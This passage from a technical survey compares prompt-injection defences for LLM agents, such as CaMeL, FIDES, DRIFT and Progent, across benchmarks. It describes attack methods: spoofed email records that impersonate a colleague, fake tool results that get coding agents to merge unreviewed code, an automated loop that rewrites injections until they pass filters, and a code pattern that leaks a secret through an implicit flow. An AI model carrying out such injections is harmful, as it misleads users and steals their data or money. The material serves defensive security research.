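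An attacker can write an email body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague's address as the second sender. Conventional software would treat the text as one body, but a language model may read it as two emails, the second from the colleague. The imitation often fooled models even when the tool had altered the attacker's punctuation so that no ordinary parser would accept it as a field boundary.

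Choi and colleagues express the difference from ordinary injection in a formula. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text. In both attacks, the model receives I, T and U + A. An ordinary injection makes it behave almost as if it had received

(I + A, T, U)

whereas data injection makes it behave almost as if it had received

(I, T + A, U)

The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with facts that the attacker has supplied.

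The researchers demonstrated the attack on widely used agents. Three browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, clicked on page elements that the attacker had chosen. A comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer could lead the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands. In another attack, a fake tool result indicated that a coding agent had already reviewed a proposed change, so the agent merged it without looking at the code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

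In tests of six models outside an agent, data injection succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON records and in 33.3% to 100% with web page data. Against agents with recent defences, ordinary instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%. Choi and colleagues report that most existing defences don't reliably stop data injection because they separate instructions from data but not trusted data from untrusted data. They say model training, input filters and dual LLM designs all take this approach.

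The client meeting shows that the protection a dual LLM design gives can depend on how it identifies the sender. Suppose the program accepts a cancellation only from the client. If ordinary software compares the sender field with the client's address, a fake record inside another email has no effect. But if the quarantined model receives the whole inbox as text and has to find the client's email, it can return the fake record instead.

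In CaMeL and FIDES, software labels data as trusted or untrusted, so a fake sender address in an email body keeps the body's untrusted label whatever the model believes. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block an email to that address. The labels give no protection where the policy accepts untrusted data, such as a yes-or-no answer that selects a branch of the plan.

### Harms that lie only in the text

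An attacker doesn't always need a tool call to cause harm. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a planted review can make the summary recommend a bad hotel, and the user may then book it. Text planted in a contract could similarly make a summary omit a penalty clause. In both cases the agent only reads text and displays an answer, so a guard on consequential actions has nothing to block.

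Such harms also occur within permitted actions, as when the agent sends John Doe a false schedule. Zingrillo and colleagues give the example of two comments posted to the same web page, one of them offensive. Both reach a proxy as the same operation. Two of the WASP attacks were of this kind, so they fell outside COBRA's scope. The FIDES and AttriGuard papers also left attacks that only change an answer's text out of their tests, so their near-zero attack success rates don't cover such attacks.

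Noninterference doesn't help much here because a useful summary has to depend on the reviews. Information-flow control can at most label the summary untrusted. An interface could show that label to the user, but the label wouldn't identify which sentence is false. DRIFT's isolator could remove an instruction to recommend a hotel, but it would not stop false claims in a review.

### Implicit flows and side channels

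The choice of branch can also leak secrets. If a program emails an outsider the word "hello" only when the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the email reveals that the balance is above the threshold without containing the balance. Explicit secrecy allows this kind of leak, called an implicit flow, because repeating the same steps with a different balance would send the same word.

To catch implicit flows, the software has to label an action according to the conditions that led to it as well as the data it uses. According to Dongol, CaMeL has a strict mode designed to do this, while its normal mode tracks only the data. Garby and colleagues found a gap in the tracking of conditions. Their example, slightly adapted, relies on a branch that the program doesn't take:

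```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp:                 rich = False
if rich:                send_email(to=outsider, body="hello")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret. The program then skips the fourth line's assignment, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label. The fifth line appears to depend only on public data, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, the fourth line sets `rich` to false and the program sends nothing. The outsider therefore learns whether the user is rich. CaMeL's interpreter does not block this leak because it changes a variable's label only when the program assigns the variable a value. Computer scientists have known about this weakness since the 1970s.

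The example shows that the tracking is incomplete, but it isn't a practical attack on CaMeL. The attacker doesn't write the program, so the privileged model would have to produce such a pattern by itself.

The second gap concerns CaMeL's retries. When a program fails, an ordinary loop outside the interpreter requests another, and the new attempt does not keep the labels from the previous one. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate one such bit per run, but CaMeL's loop can repeat the leak. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 well-chosen attempts would be enough to identify it. CaMeL's designers acknowledged that error messages carry information between attempts, so CaMeL censors them.

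Peters-Gill and colleagues responded to both points. Multi-CaMeL inherits the first gap because it extends CaMeL's interpreter. They concede that the current software may let untrusted text into a message between agents, and they call fixing this important future work. The second gap doesn't affect Multi-CaMeL, because it doesn't retry failed programs.

#### LLMbda's stronger guarantee

Garby and colleagues' solution is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Its interpreter closes the first gap by stopping a program when a secret condition would change public state. Randori, the agent they wrote in LLMbda, closes the second by testing and repairing its program on made-up data and running only the finished program on the real data.

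They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a task, and checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. Because a model's output is random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν give the probability of each outcome that an observer can see in two runs that differ only in hidden data. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The theorem states that there is a third set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every outcome

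μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω

The theorem allows an agent to send "done" with probability 0.9 for one bank balance and 0.7 for another, and otherwise stop, because ω can give "done" a probability of 0.9. It rules out an agent that always sends "yes" for one balance and "no" for the other, because ω would have to give both words a probability of 1, for a total of 2. More generally, the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities can't exceed the average chance that a run doesn't finish, which is 0.2 in the first example.

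Endorsement weakens this guarantee for untrusted data by design, but a second theorem shows that endorsement still can't expose secrets. Neither theorem covers whether the labels on incoming data are correct or whether an endorsement was wise.

### The machine-checked comparison

Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents, including the assistant that may send the user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Dongol's definition, which counts a leak only if no honest-looking input could have caused it, compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same guard but a model that never obeys untrusted text. A leak is a pair of secrets that the attacker can tell apart by sending the same text in both cases. In simplified form, an agent is relatively secure if

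leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

The theorem about revoking tools at the first untrusted read uses this definition. Dongol also proved or refuted the property for 25 small example agents in Isabelle, another proof assistant. These agents model the mechanisms, not complete products such as CaMeL.

| Modelled defence | Result | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Leaks | The attacker's instruction can work in spite of the marks, unless the model is assumed to respect them |
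| Dual LLM without tags | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy private notes into an answer that the plan sends |
| Dual LLM with CaMeL-style tags | Secure against every modelled attack | It also refuses the honest reply, and it leaks if the attacker can see refused requests |
| The same tags, with a branch on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The branch determines which of two public values the agent sends |
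| A list of permitted web addresses | Secure against two particular attacks | Another injection could leak a bit by requesting a permitted or a forbidden address depending on a secret |

The fourth result confirms that tags that track only data flow miss implicit flows. Dongol modelled CaMeL's normal mode and left the strict mode to future work.

Several results depend on what the attacker can observe. One modelled attacker sees only the contents and order of the messages that reach it. A second also sees their timing, and a third can see error messages or logs of refused requests as well. Timing and refusals can act as side channels, which reveal information through the system's behaviour rather than message contents. Although the second attacker sees more than the first, an agent can be secure against the second and still leak information to the first, because the security definition compares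 different pairs of runs for each.

Relative security can also be too lenient. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell anyone who guesses a secret number whether the guess is right, and an injection makes it send the number instead. The basic definition still counts this as secure, because for any two numbers, some guess would have told them apart. A stricter version doesn't, because it requires that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret. The theorem about revoking tools also holds under the stricter version. Neither version measures usefulness, so a guard that refuses every call counts as relatively secure.

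The proofs need a plan that is fixed in advance, so they don't apply to the ordinary agent loop. They also assume that every tool call and untrusted read passes through the guard, and that the attacker sees nothing when the agent shows the user an answer. An answer containing an image that loads from the attacker's server would break that last assumption. The proofs also assume that attackers can't write to any source the plan treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers can't count as a trusted source.

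## Measured security and usefulness compared

Most results so far come from the teams that designed the defences, and each team chose its own model, attacks and benchmark settings. Five papers from 2026 each compare several defences under the same test. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues) uses tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues) uses an automated attacker that adjusts its text to each defence. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues) covers agents that do everything through a command line. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues) generates attacks that change only the content of an agent's actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues) surveys 41 defences and tests several on tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads.

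The table lists most of these results alongside the designers' own. Figures in brackets are for the same agent without the defence. "Adaptive" marks attacks adjusted to the defence, and "attacked" marks utility measured during attacks. ROPE is a guard that traces each sensitive argument of a tool call and blocks the call if its value came from untrusted content instead of the user.

| Defence | Mechanism | Tested by | Benchmark | Model | Attack success | Utility |
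|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Program written in advance, tagged data | Its designers | AgentDojo | o3 | 0% within its threat model | 77% attacked (84%) |
| | | Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo, adaptive | GPT-4o-mini | 0% (52.4%) | 26.3% (66.7%) |
| | | Li and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 0% (37.8%) | 0% (53.3%) |
| | | Chang and colleagues | 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases | GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.5% (17.5%) | 27.5% attacked |
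| CaMeL-style gate | Policy on shell commands | Nguyen and colleagues | INFUSE | GPT-4o-mini | 43.0% (46.5%) | 31.5% attacked (54.0%) |
| FIDES | Labels, untrusted data in variables | Its designers | AgentDojo | o1 | 0% | 60.8% (84.0%) |
| RTBAS | Labels on relevant data only | Its designers | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 0% of attacks that break the policy | 7.4% to 10% lower than undefended |
| ROPE | Source check on arguments | Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo, adaptive | GPT-4o-mini | 4.4% (52.4%) | 59.6% (66.7%) |
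| | | Ma and colleagues | AgentDyn, adaptive | GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% (59.1%) | 43.3% (46.7%) |
| PACE-P | Permissions and source tracing | Its designers | Selected AgentDojo cases | Qwen-3.8-27B | 0% (37.4%) | 67.2% (76.8%) |
| AttriGuard | Second run on rewritten data | Its designers | AgentDojo | GPT-4.1-mini | Zero or nearly zero | 70.6% |
| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments | Its designers | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 1.0% (39.9%) | About the same as undefended |
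| | | LaunchSafe Research | Part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2% (25.8%) | 27.1% attacked (45.2%) |
| | | Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo, adaptive | GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% (52.4%) | 63.2% (66.7%) |
| | | Li and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 1.7% (37.8%) | 6.7% (53.3%) |
| Progent-style gate | Rules on shell commands | Nguyen and colleagues | INFUSE | GPT-4o-mini | 43.0% (46.5%) | 17.0% attacked (54.0%) |
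| DRIFT | Plan that can change | Its designers | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% (30.7%) | 57.3% (63.6%) |
| | | Ma and colleagues | AgentDojo, adaptive | GPT-4o-mini | 6.4% (52.4%) | 49.1% (66.7%) |
| | | Li and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 0.8% (37.8%) | 30.0% (53.3%) |
| Tool filter | List of allowed tools | DRIFT's designers | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% (30.7%) | Little change |
| | | Li and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 4.2% (37.8%) | 8.3% (53.3%) |

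Rows from different tests can't be ranked together, because the choice of model can affect the results more than the defence does. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases on an undefended GPT-4o-mini and in 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence would appear effective on Haiku. It is safer to compare each figure with the one in brackets beside it.

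The versions of AgentDojo differ too. Ma and colleagues left out workspace, the largest suite, because their agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. That left 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases.

The software around the model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a command-line agent. They took 456 attacks that had succeeded there and repeated them with the same models and tasks in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 22.4% succeeded again.

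Some researchers also tested their own work. Hao Li is first author on both AgentDyn and DRIFT, and Xinhang Ma is first author on both AutoDojo and ROPE.

### AgentDyn: tasks that need a new plan

For most AgentDojo tasks, a model can work out the whole sequence of tool calls from the user's request. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. FIDES's designers classed 20 as data-dependent, but their definition also covers tasks that an agent can handle with a condition written in advance.

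A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore loses little usefulness on AgentDojo. AgentDyn, published in February 2026, has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require replanning. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent chooses from 33 tools instead of 20. Combining each task with the attacker goals for its suite gives 560 attack cases.

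Every task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, which the agent must follow to finish the task. For example, a checkout page might include an instruction to log in first, and logging in might require a code from the user's email. The planted attacks appear only where a stranger could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page. In AgentDojo, by contrast, an injection may appear in the main text of a harmless person's own website.

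The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed with no attack present.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% |

The tool filter fails because it chooses the tools before the agent has read anything. For example, it withholds the email tool from a shopping task, so the agent can't fetch the login code. CaMeL has the same problem because it writes its program in advance, and the program has to cover steps that nobody can foresee.

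Progent can revise its rules during a task, but its rule writer made mistakes when choosing permissions from such a large set of tools. Li and colleagues found that these mistakes accumulated over long tasks until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did best of the four because its validator can add steps to the plan. GPT-4o still lost more than two fifths of its utility with DRIFT, because DRIFT checks each new step against the plan the model wrote at the start.

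CaMeL's zeros may also be partly due to a lack of policies and tool descriptions like those its designers wrote for AgentDojo. Without them, CaMeL would do badly in a new suite even on tasks it could plan. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each suite. The fixed program is probably still the main cause, because all 60 tasks require replanning.

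AgentDyn is much weaker evidence about security. Attack success stayed below 6% with all four defences, but an agent that completes no tasks has little opportunity to do harm. Li and colleagues used AgentDojo's standard attack without adapting it, and they focused on older models because newer ones have probably seen that attack in training. They describe the benchmark as primarily a test of usefulness.

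Meta SecAlign, which works inside the model, had the best balance of security and usefulness in their results. It completed 55.0% of tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. But Nasr and colleagues broke this model with an adaptive attack, so the 9.0% does not predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### Over-defence

AgentDojo's data rarely contains an instruction that the agent should follow, so a filter can delete everything that looks like an instruction and still score well. On AgentDyn, the same filter also deletes the request to log in, which the agent should follow. GPT-4o completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with Protect AI's detector in place, and 10% with PIGuard.

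With PromptGuard 2, another filter, GPT-4o completed 60.0% of the tasks when there was no attack but only 20.8% under attack. When the filter detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including whatever the agent needed from it. Measuring utility only without attacks doesn't reveal this kind of over-defence.

Over-defence can also make a system look more secure and more efficient than it is. Wang and colleagues measured running times on their own benchmark, AgentPI, with GPT-4o-mini. The agent took 79% as long with Progent as it did undefended, and 84% as long with the tool filter, even though a guard adds work. It was faster because the defences refused actions early, which ended the tasks. With Progent, it completed fewer than 30% of them.

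AgentPI consists of tasks in which the agent is supposed to act on what it reads. The user might tell it to take an account number from a document, choose between two actions depending on a weather report, book the cheapest option on a list, or follow the instructions in a particular file. For each type of task, Wang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits the agent's reliance on what it reads.

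Progent and MELON, which compares the agent's calls with those of a second run, reduced attack success almost to zero when the attack tried to make the agent use a different tool or abused the user's permission to follow instructions in a file. Attack success remained high when the attacker replaced the account number, invented a weather report or distorted a price comparison. In these cases the agent makes a call that the user's task includes, so checking whether the call is allowed does not reveal the attack.

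By the survey's count, 34 of the 41 defences can't handle such tasks on their own because they treat the user's prompt as the only source of authority, though some can with a person's help. Progent is among the other seven, but its low utility on AgentPI shows that a defence can be designed to allow for such tasks and still fail most of them.

### AutoDojo: attacks that adapt by trial and error

Ma and colleagues studied how much security remains when an ordinary attacker can try again. Their attacker doesn't see the agent, its reasoning or its defence, and knows only what the literature says about defences in general. The attacker plants a text and measures how often it works, for example by counting the payments that arrive. AutoDojo automates this process in a loop.

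1. The software tries out existing injections. Each one's score is the number of different user tasks during which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the five best attempts with their scores and works out which type of defence is probably in place.
3. It writes one new injection by revising an earlier one, combining two, or changing to a different style.
4. The software plants the new text, runs the defended agent on the same user tasks and adds the score to the list.
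5. After six rounds, the loop returns the best of the new injections.

The table compares this attack with AgentDojo's standard one, which stays the same for every defence. The figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, standard | GPT-4o-mini, adaptive | GPT-5.4-mini, standard | GPT-5.4-mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% | 0% | 5.1% |
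| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Protect AI's detector | 7.2% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

The adaptive rate is sometimes lower because the loop may not return an injection it started with. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better, so the higher rate is the fairer estimate.

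Filters lost the most protection under adaptive attacks. In one banking case, PIGuard removed most of the standard injection from a bill, leaving nothing for the agent to act on. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary invoice with changed payment details and contained no sentence that read as an instruction. PIGuard let all of it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

Showing the attacker PIGuard's confidence scores lowered the attack success rate from 28.0% to 23.4%. The injections became better at passing the filter but worse at getting the agent to follow them.

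The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled on GPT-4o-mini and rose from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model that DRIFT uses to detect conflicting instructions, which is in effect a filter. CaMeL and ROPE held up better because they check where an argument came from, and rewording an injection doesn't change its source.

Progent also resisted the attacks well, although the test was less demanding for Progent and DRIFT than for the other defences. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks against versions of these two defences that used an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to write the rules or plans. They then measured attack success against versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who could practise on the GPT-4o versions would probably succeed more often.

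Progent kept most of its utility on these AgentDojo suites, losing 3.5 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 10.6 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Ma and colleagues found that it performed as badly on AgentDyn as Li and colleagues had reported. With GPT-4o-mini under adaptive attack, the agent completed the user's task in 12.0% of cases and the attacker's in 12.7%.

Increasing the number of rounds from six to twelve raised the attack success rate against PIGuard to 30.8%. AutoDojo's results are therefore a minimum for what adaptive attackers can achieve, and the low rates for CaMeL, ROPE and Progent don't rule out a better attack.

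### How much the user leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content.

- **Fully specified.** The request names the action and all its details, as when the user asks the agent to change her address and types in the new one.
- **Parameters open.** The request names the action, but at least one detail comes from outside, such as the amount and the payee in a bill.
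- **Action open.** The request leaves the action itself to outside content, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

By these definitions, sending John Doe today's schedule is a task with open parameters, because the body of the email comes from the calendar.

On an undefended GPT-4o-mini, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases with an open action, 63.9% of those with open parameters and 43.3% of those that were fully specified. Filters seemed to remove this difference, but it returned under the adaptive attack, which succeeded against PIGuard in 54.2%, 31.1% and 17.3% of cases respectively.

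Action-open tasks are the hardest to protect because the user has told the agent to take instructions from the data. If the task is to carry out a to-do list, an attacker who can add an item doesn't need to disguise it or distract the agent, because nothing in the request distinguishes that item from the user's own. A rule writer that sees only the request can't tell which tools the items will need, so it has to permit too much or too little.

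Progent and DRIFT were too restrictive on many of these tasks. They permitted only tools that read data, which blocks the attacker's payment but also any payment that is really on the list. There were only 24 action-open cases, and the adaptive attack succeeded in two of them against Progent (8.3%) and one against DRIFT (4.2%).

The pattern also appeared in AgentDyn's GitHub and shopping suites, but not in its daily-life suite. Attack success on fully specified tasks was at most 25.4% in the GitHub suite and 15.3% in the shopping suite, but reached 77.8% on action-open tasks. In the daily-life suite, more than 66% of attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded for every type of task. The agent went through similar steps there whatever the user requested, so it read similar amounts of planted text. How much the agent reads may therefore matter as much as how much the user delegates.

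### Why the results for CaMeL disagree

CaMeL's utility scores in the summary table range from 0% to 77%. Its security results also vary. In the PACE tests, 36.1% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded with GPT-5.6-Luna, while Chang and colleagues measured 2.5% with the same model. The worst result appears to be in INFUSE, where a defence modelled on CaMeL hardly changed attack success.

#### INFUSE: a gate without the rest of CaMeL

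INFUSE has 40 tasks, such as debugging software, organising files and deploying an application. The agent has a single tool, a command line in an isolated container, and issues one command per turn. The 56 attacks include attempts to steal keys and passwords, create administrator accounts and install unverified software.

Nguyen and colleagues did not move all of CaMeL to this setting, which they considered beyond the scope of their work. Instead, they built a gate that derives a policy from the user's request, never changes it in response to untrusted data, and checks each command before it runs. They adapted Progent in a similar way, by splitting commands into parts and checking the parts against a list of permitted ones. The table gives attack success rates from up to 200 matched cases per model and defence.

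| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style gate | Progent-style gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Nine of the ten differences from the undefended agent are within the margin of error. The exception is the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style gate. This model's low attack success rate in the main INFUSE test came from runs that stopped at a spending limit, so the increase may be due more to how long the runs lasted than to the gate.

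The gate lacks CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The planning model reads every file directly and then chooses its next command, as in an ordinary agent. INFUSE therefore tests a version of CaMeL without the fixed program, and it was the fixed program that gave most of the protection in the banking tests by Garby and colleagues.

A policy is also harder to write for a command line. AgentDojo has separate tools for sending money and reading files, so a rule can treat them differently. A command line does everything through one tool, and a user who wants software installed has to permit commands that could also install the attacker's software.

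The scoring may understate the gate's effect. In these results, a language model judged each run and counted an attack as successful if the injection had changed what the agent did or decided to do. The guidelines for human reviewers use the same rule and include unsuccessful attempts. If an agent tried to send a key to the attacker and the gate blocked the command, the judge could therefore still count the attack as successful. AgentDojo's code instead checks whether the harm occurred.

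The gates also reduced utility under attack on GPT-4o-mini, from 54.0% to 31.5% with the CaMeL-style gate and to 17.0% with the Progent-style one. Two defences that rely on the model did better in INFUSE. With Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter version, 7.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 29.6% for the model it was built from. On a similar set of cases, repeated reminders to ignore instructions in the data reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. But these attacks were fixed in advance, and both approaches have failed against adaptive attacks.

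Nguyen and colleagues seem right to limit their conclusion to their own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. Their result is most useful as a warning to developers not to expect CaMeL's guarantees from a simple policy check added to a coding agent.

#### Attacks on content instead of tools

Chang and colleagues describe prompt injections by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the injection and whether it tries to alter the agent's memory. The nine benchmarks they examined leave 19 of the 144 pairwise combinations of these properties untested. To show that the gaps matter, they paired each of the 40 workspace tasks in the original AgentDojo with one randomly chosen attack, then had a model rewrite the cases to give them three properties that rarely occur together.

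In the new cases, the attack takes effect only under a stated condition, concerns the same subject as the user's task, and changes only the content of the agent's actions. For example, it might alter the text of an email the user asked for but would not make the agent send an additional email.

None of the 40 original attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6-Luna, with or without a defence. The rewritten attacks succeeded in seven cases without a defence, eight with MELON, three with PromptArmor (a model that removes injected instructions) and one with CaMeL. That one case gives CaMeL an attack success rate of 2.5%, but with so few tests the true rate could be as high as 13%.

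Writing the program in advance doesn't protect against these attacks, because they leave the sequence of tools unchanged. Any protection has to come from CaMeL's policies and type checks, or from the agent failing before the attack can matter. The second explanation is plausible because CaMeL completed only 11 of the 40 user tasks under attack. PromptArmor completed 36, but it relies on recognising malicious text, and the researchers did not adapt their attacks to it.

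#### The model that writes the program

CaMeL's utility also depends heavily on the choice of model. Ma and colleagues tested it with its designers' own software and policies. It completed 26.3% of their AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini, 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and 38.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, even though DeepSeek V4 Flash did better than GPT-5.4-mini without a defence (89.5% compared with 77.2%). Evidently, a model that does well in an ordinary agent loop isn't necessarily good at writing a program for data it can't see.

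### Capabilities and labels by type of task

None of the five papers tests CaMeL alongside FIDES or RTBAS under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues only classify them. According to their survey, CaMeL is limited to tasks the agent can plan in advance. They also say that when an action depends on what the agent reads, RTBAS needs a person's help and FIDES does not. FIDES's designers are more cautious, and say it can complete such tasks only if the policy accepts a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

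The AutoDojo tests of CaMeL and ROPE come closest to a direct comparison. ROPE, like a label-based system, tracks where data came from while the agent plans step by step. The table gives utility on GPT-5.4-mini when there is no attack, and the number of tasks of each type.

| Suite | Fully specified | Parameters open | Action open | No defence | CaMeL | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 13 | 7 | 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
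| Banking | 4 | 11 | 1 | 62.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 0 | 18 | 3 | 95.2% | 42.9% | 85.7% |

CaMeL lost no utility in the travel suite, where users specify most tasks in full, but lost more than half in the Slack suite, where they always leave something unspecified. The pattern was the same with Claude Haiku 4.5, with no loss in travel and a drop from 95.2% to 23.8% in Slack. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, as CaMeL completed only 10% of the travel tasks with it, but this older model was generally poor at writing CaMeL programs.

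CaMeL and ROPE each let through 7 of the 389 adaptive attacks on GPT-5.4-mini. All seven against CaMeL were in the travel suite, where AgentDojo's scoring code had once wrongly counted quoted hotel reviews as a successful attack, so some may not have actually succeeded. Six of the seven against ROPE were in the Slack suite. CaMeL let through no attacks in the banking or Slack suites on any of the five models.

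ROPE also kept most of the agent's utility on AgentDyn, completing 43.3% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent. This suggests that CaMeL loses more utility from its fixed program than from its checks on where data came from.

FIDES and RTBAS are stricter than ROPE because they also label the decision to make a call, so the same should not be expected of them. ROPE checks sensitive arguments, so it offers less protection against an injected call that uses only details from the user's request.

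The next table shows how CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS would handle one task of each type. It assumes that FIDES and RTBAS require a trusted context for consequential actions, and that CaMeL's payment policy requires a trusted payee.

| Task | CaMeL | FIDES | RTBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the address to one in the request | Completes it | Completes it | Completes it, and asks the user only if the screener wrongly selects untrusted data |
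| Pay the bill in a file | Blocks the payment or asks the user | Pays, unless the policy also requires a trusted payee | Asks the user |
| Do everything on a to-do list on a web page | Fails, unless the program covers every possible item | Reads the list but blocks its consequential actions | Reads the list and asks the user before each consequential action |

The three systems differ least on the address change, where an injection can influence almost nothing. On the to-do list, FIDES and RTBAS can do more than CaMeL because they can read the items before deciding what to do. FIDES can complete the harmless items, and RTBAS can complete the rest if the user approves them.

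In the bill example, the result depends more on the policy than on the choice between capabilities and labels. The CaMeL tests required a trusted payee, but the FIDES tests did not. Tasks with open parameters are the most common type in the AutoDojo test, making up 36 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks. This difference in policy could therefore account for much of the gap between the published utility scores of CaMeL and FIDES, but measuring how much would require testing both with the same policies.

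## Human approval and use in existing agents

When a guard cannot clear a tool call, it can refuse the call or ask the user to approve it. If it refuses, the task fails unless the agent finds another way to finish it. Asking lets the task continue, but it takes the user's time and makes security depend on the user's answer.

### Two measures of autonomy

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argued in February 2026 that the usual comparison between guarded and undefended agents is unfair, because in benchmarks guarded agents get no human approvals while undefended agents run every call without asking. Real agents often have less freedom. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, runs read-only tools without asking but needs its user's approval for the others. A defence that can clear some of those calls reduces the number of approvals the user has to give, but a benchmark that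 counts only completed tasks does not measure this benefit.

They propose two measures. For each task, let v be the number of times a person has to step in because a call violates the policy.

HITL load = the sum of v over all completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v ≤ k) / (number of all tasks)

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals.

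The table applies both measures to three agents on four invented tasks. The first agent has no labels and asks the user before every consequential action. The second uses labels and asks only when a call breaks a policy. The third can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document.

| Task | Asks every time | Labels | Labels and endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send John Doe the schedule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
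| Delete a meeting if the client has cancelled it by email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry out the ten items on an emailed to-do list | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Book the hotel that a friend recommended | Not completed | Not completed | Not completed |
| **HITL load** | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| **TCR@0** | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| **TCR@1** | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| **TCR@∞** | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If neither agent may ask for help, the agent with labels completes one task and the agent without labels completes none. The usual comparison instead sets a TCR@0 of 25% for the agent with labels against a TCR@∞ of 75% for the agent without them, so labels appear to reduce the number of completed tasks by two thirds.

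Real tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 interventions per benchmark run. Adding labels and policy checks reduced this to 32.4 without changing the share of tasks completed (62.5%).

Kolluri and colleagues leave failed tasks out of the HITL load because the agent mostly kept repeating blocked calls in those runs, and a person would soon have stopped it. This favours agents that complete fewer tasks. With GPT-4o, for example, FIDES needed 7.8 interventions, but it completed 56.3% of the tasks with unlimited approvals, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary agent. The HITL load also counts every question equally, although checking a long document takes more effort than checking an email's recipient.

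### PRUDENTIA: planning to ask less

PRUDENTIA, the extension of FIDES by Kolluri and colleagues, plans around the policies to avoid unnecessary questions.

1. The description of each tool includes its policy, and the planner keeps track of whether its context is still trusted.
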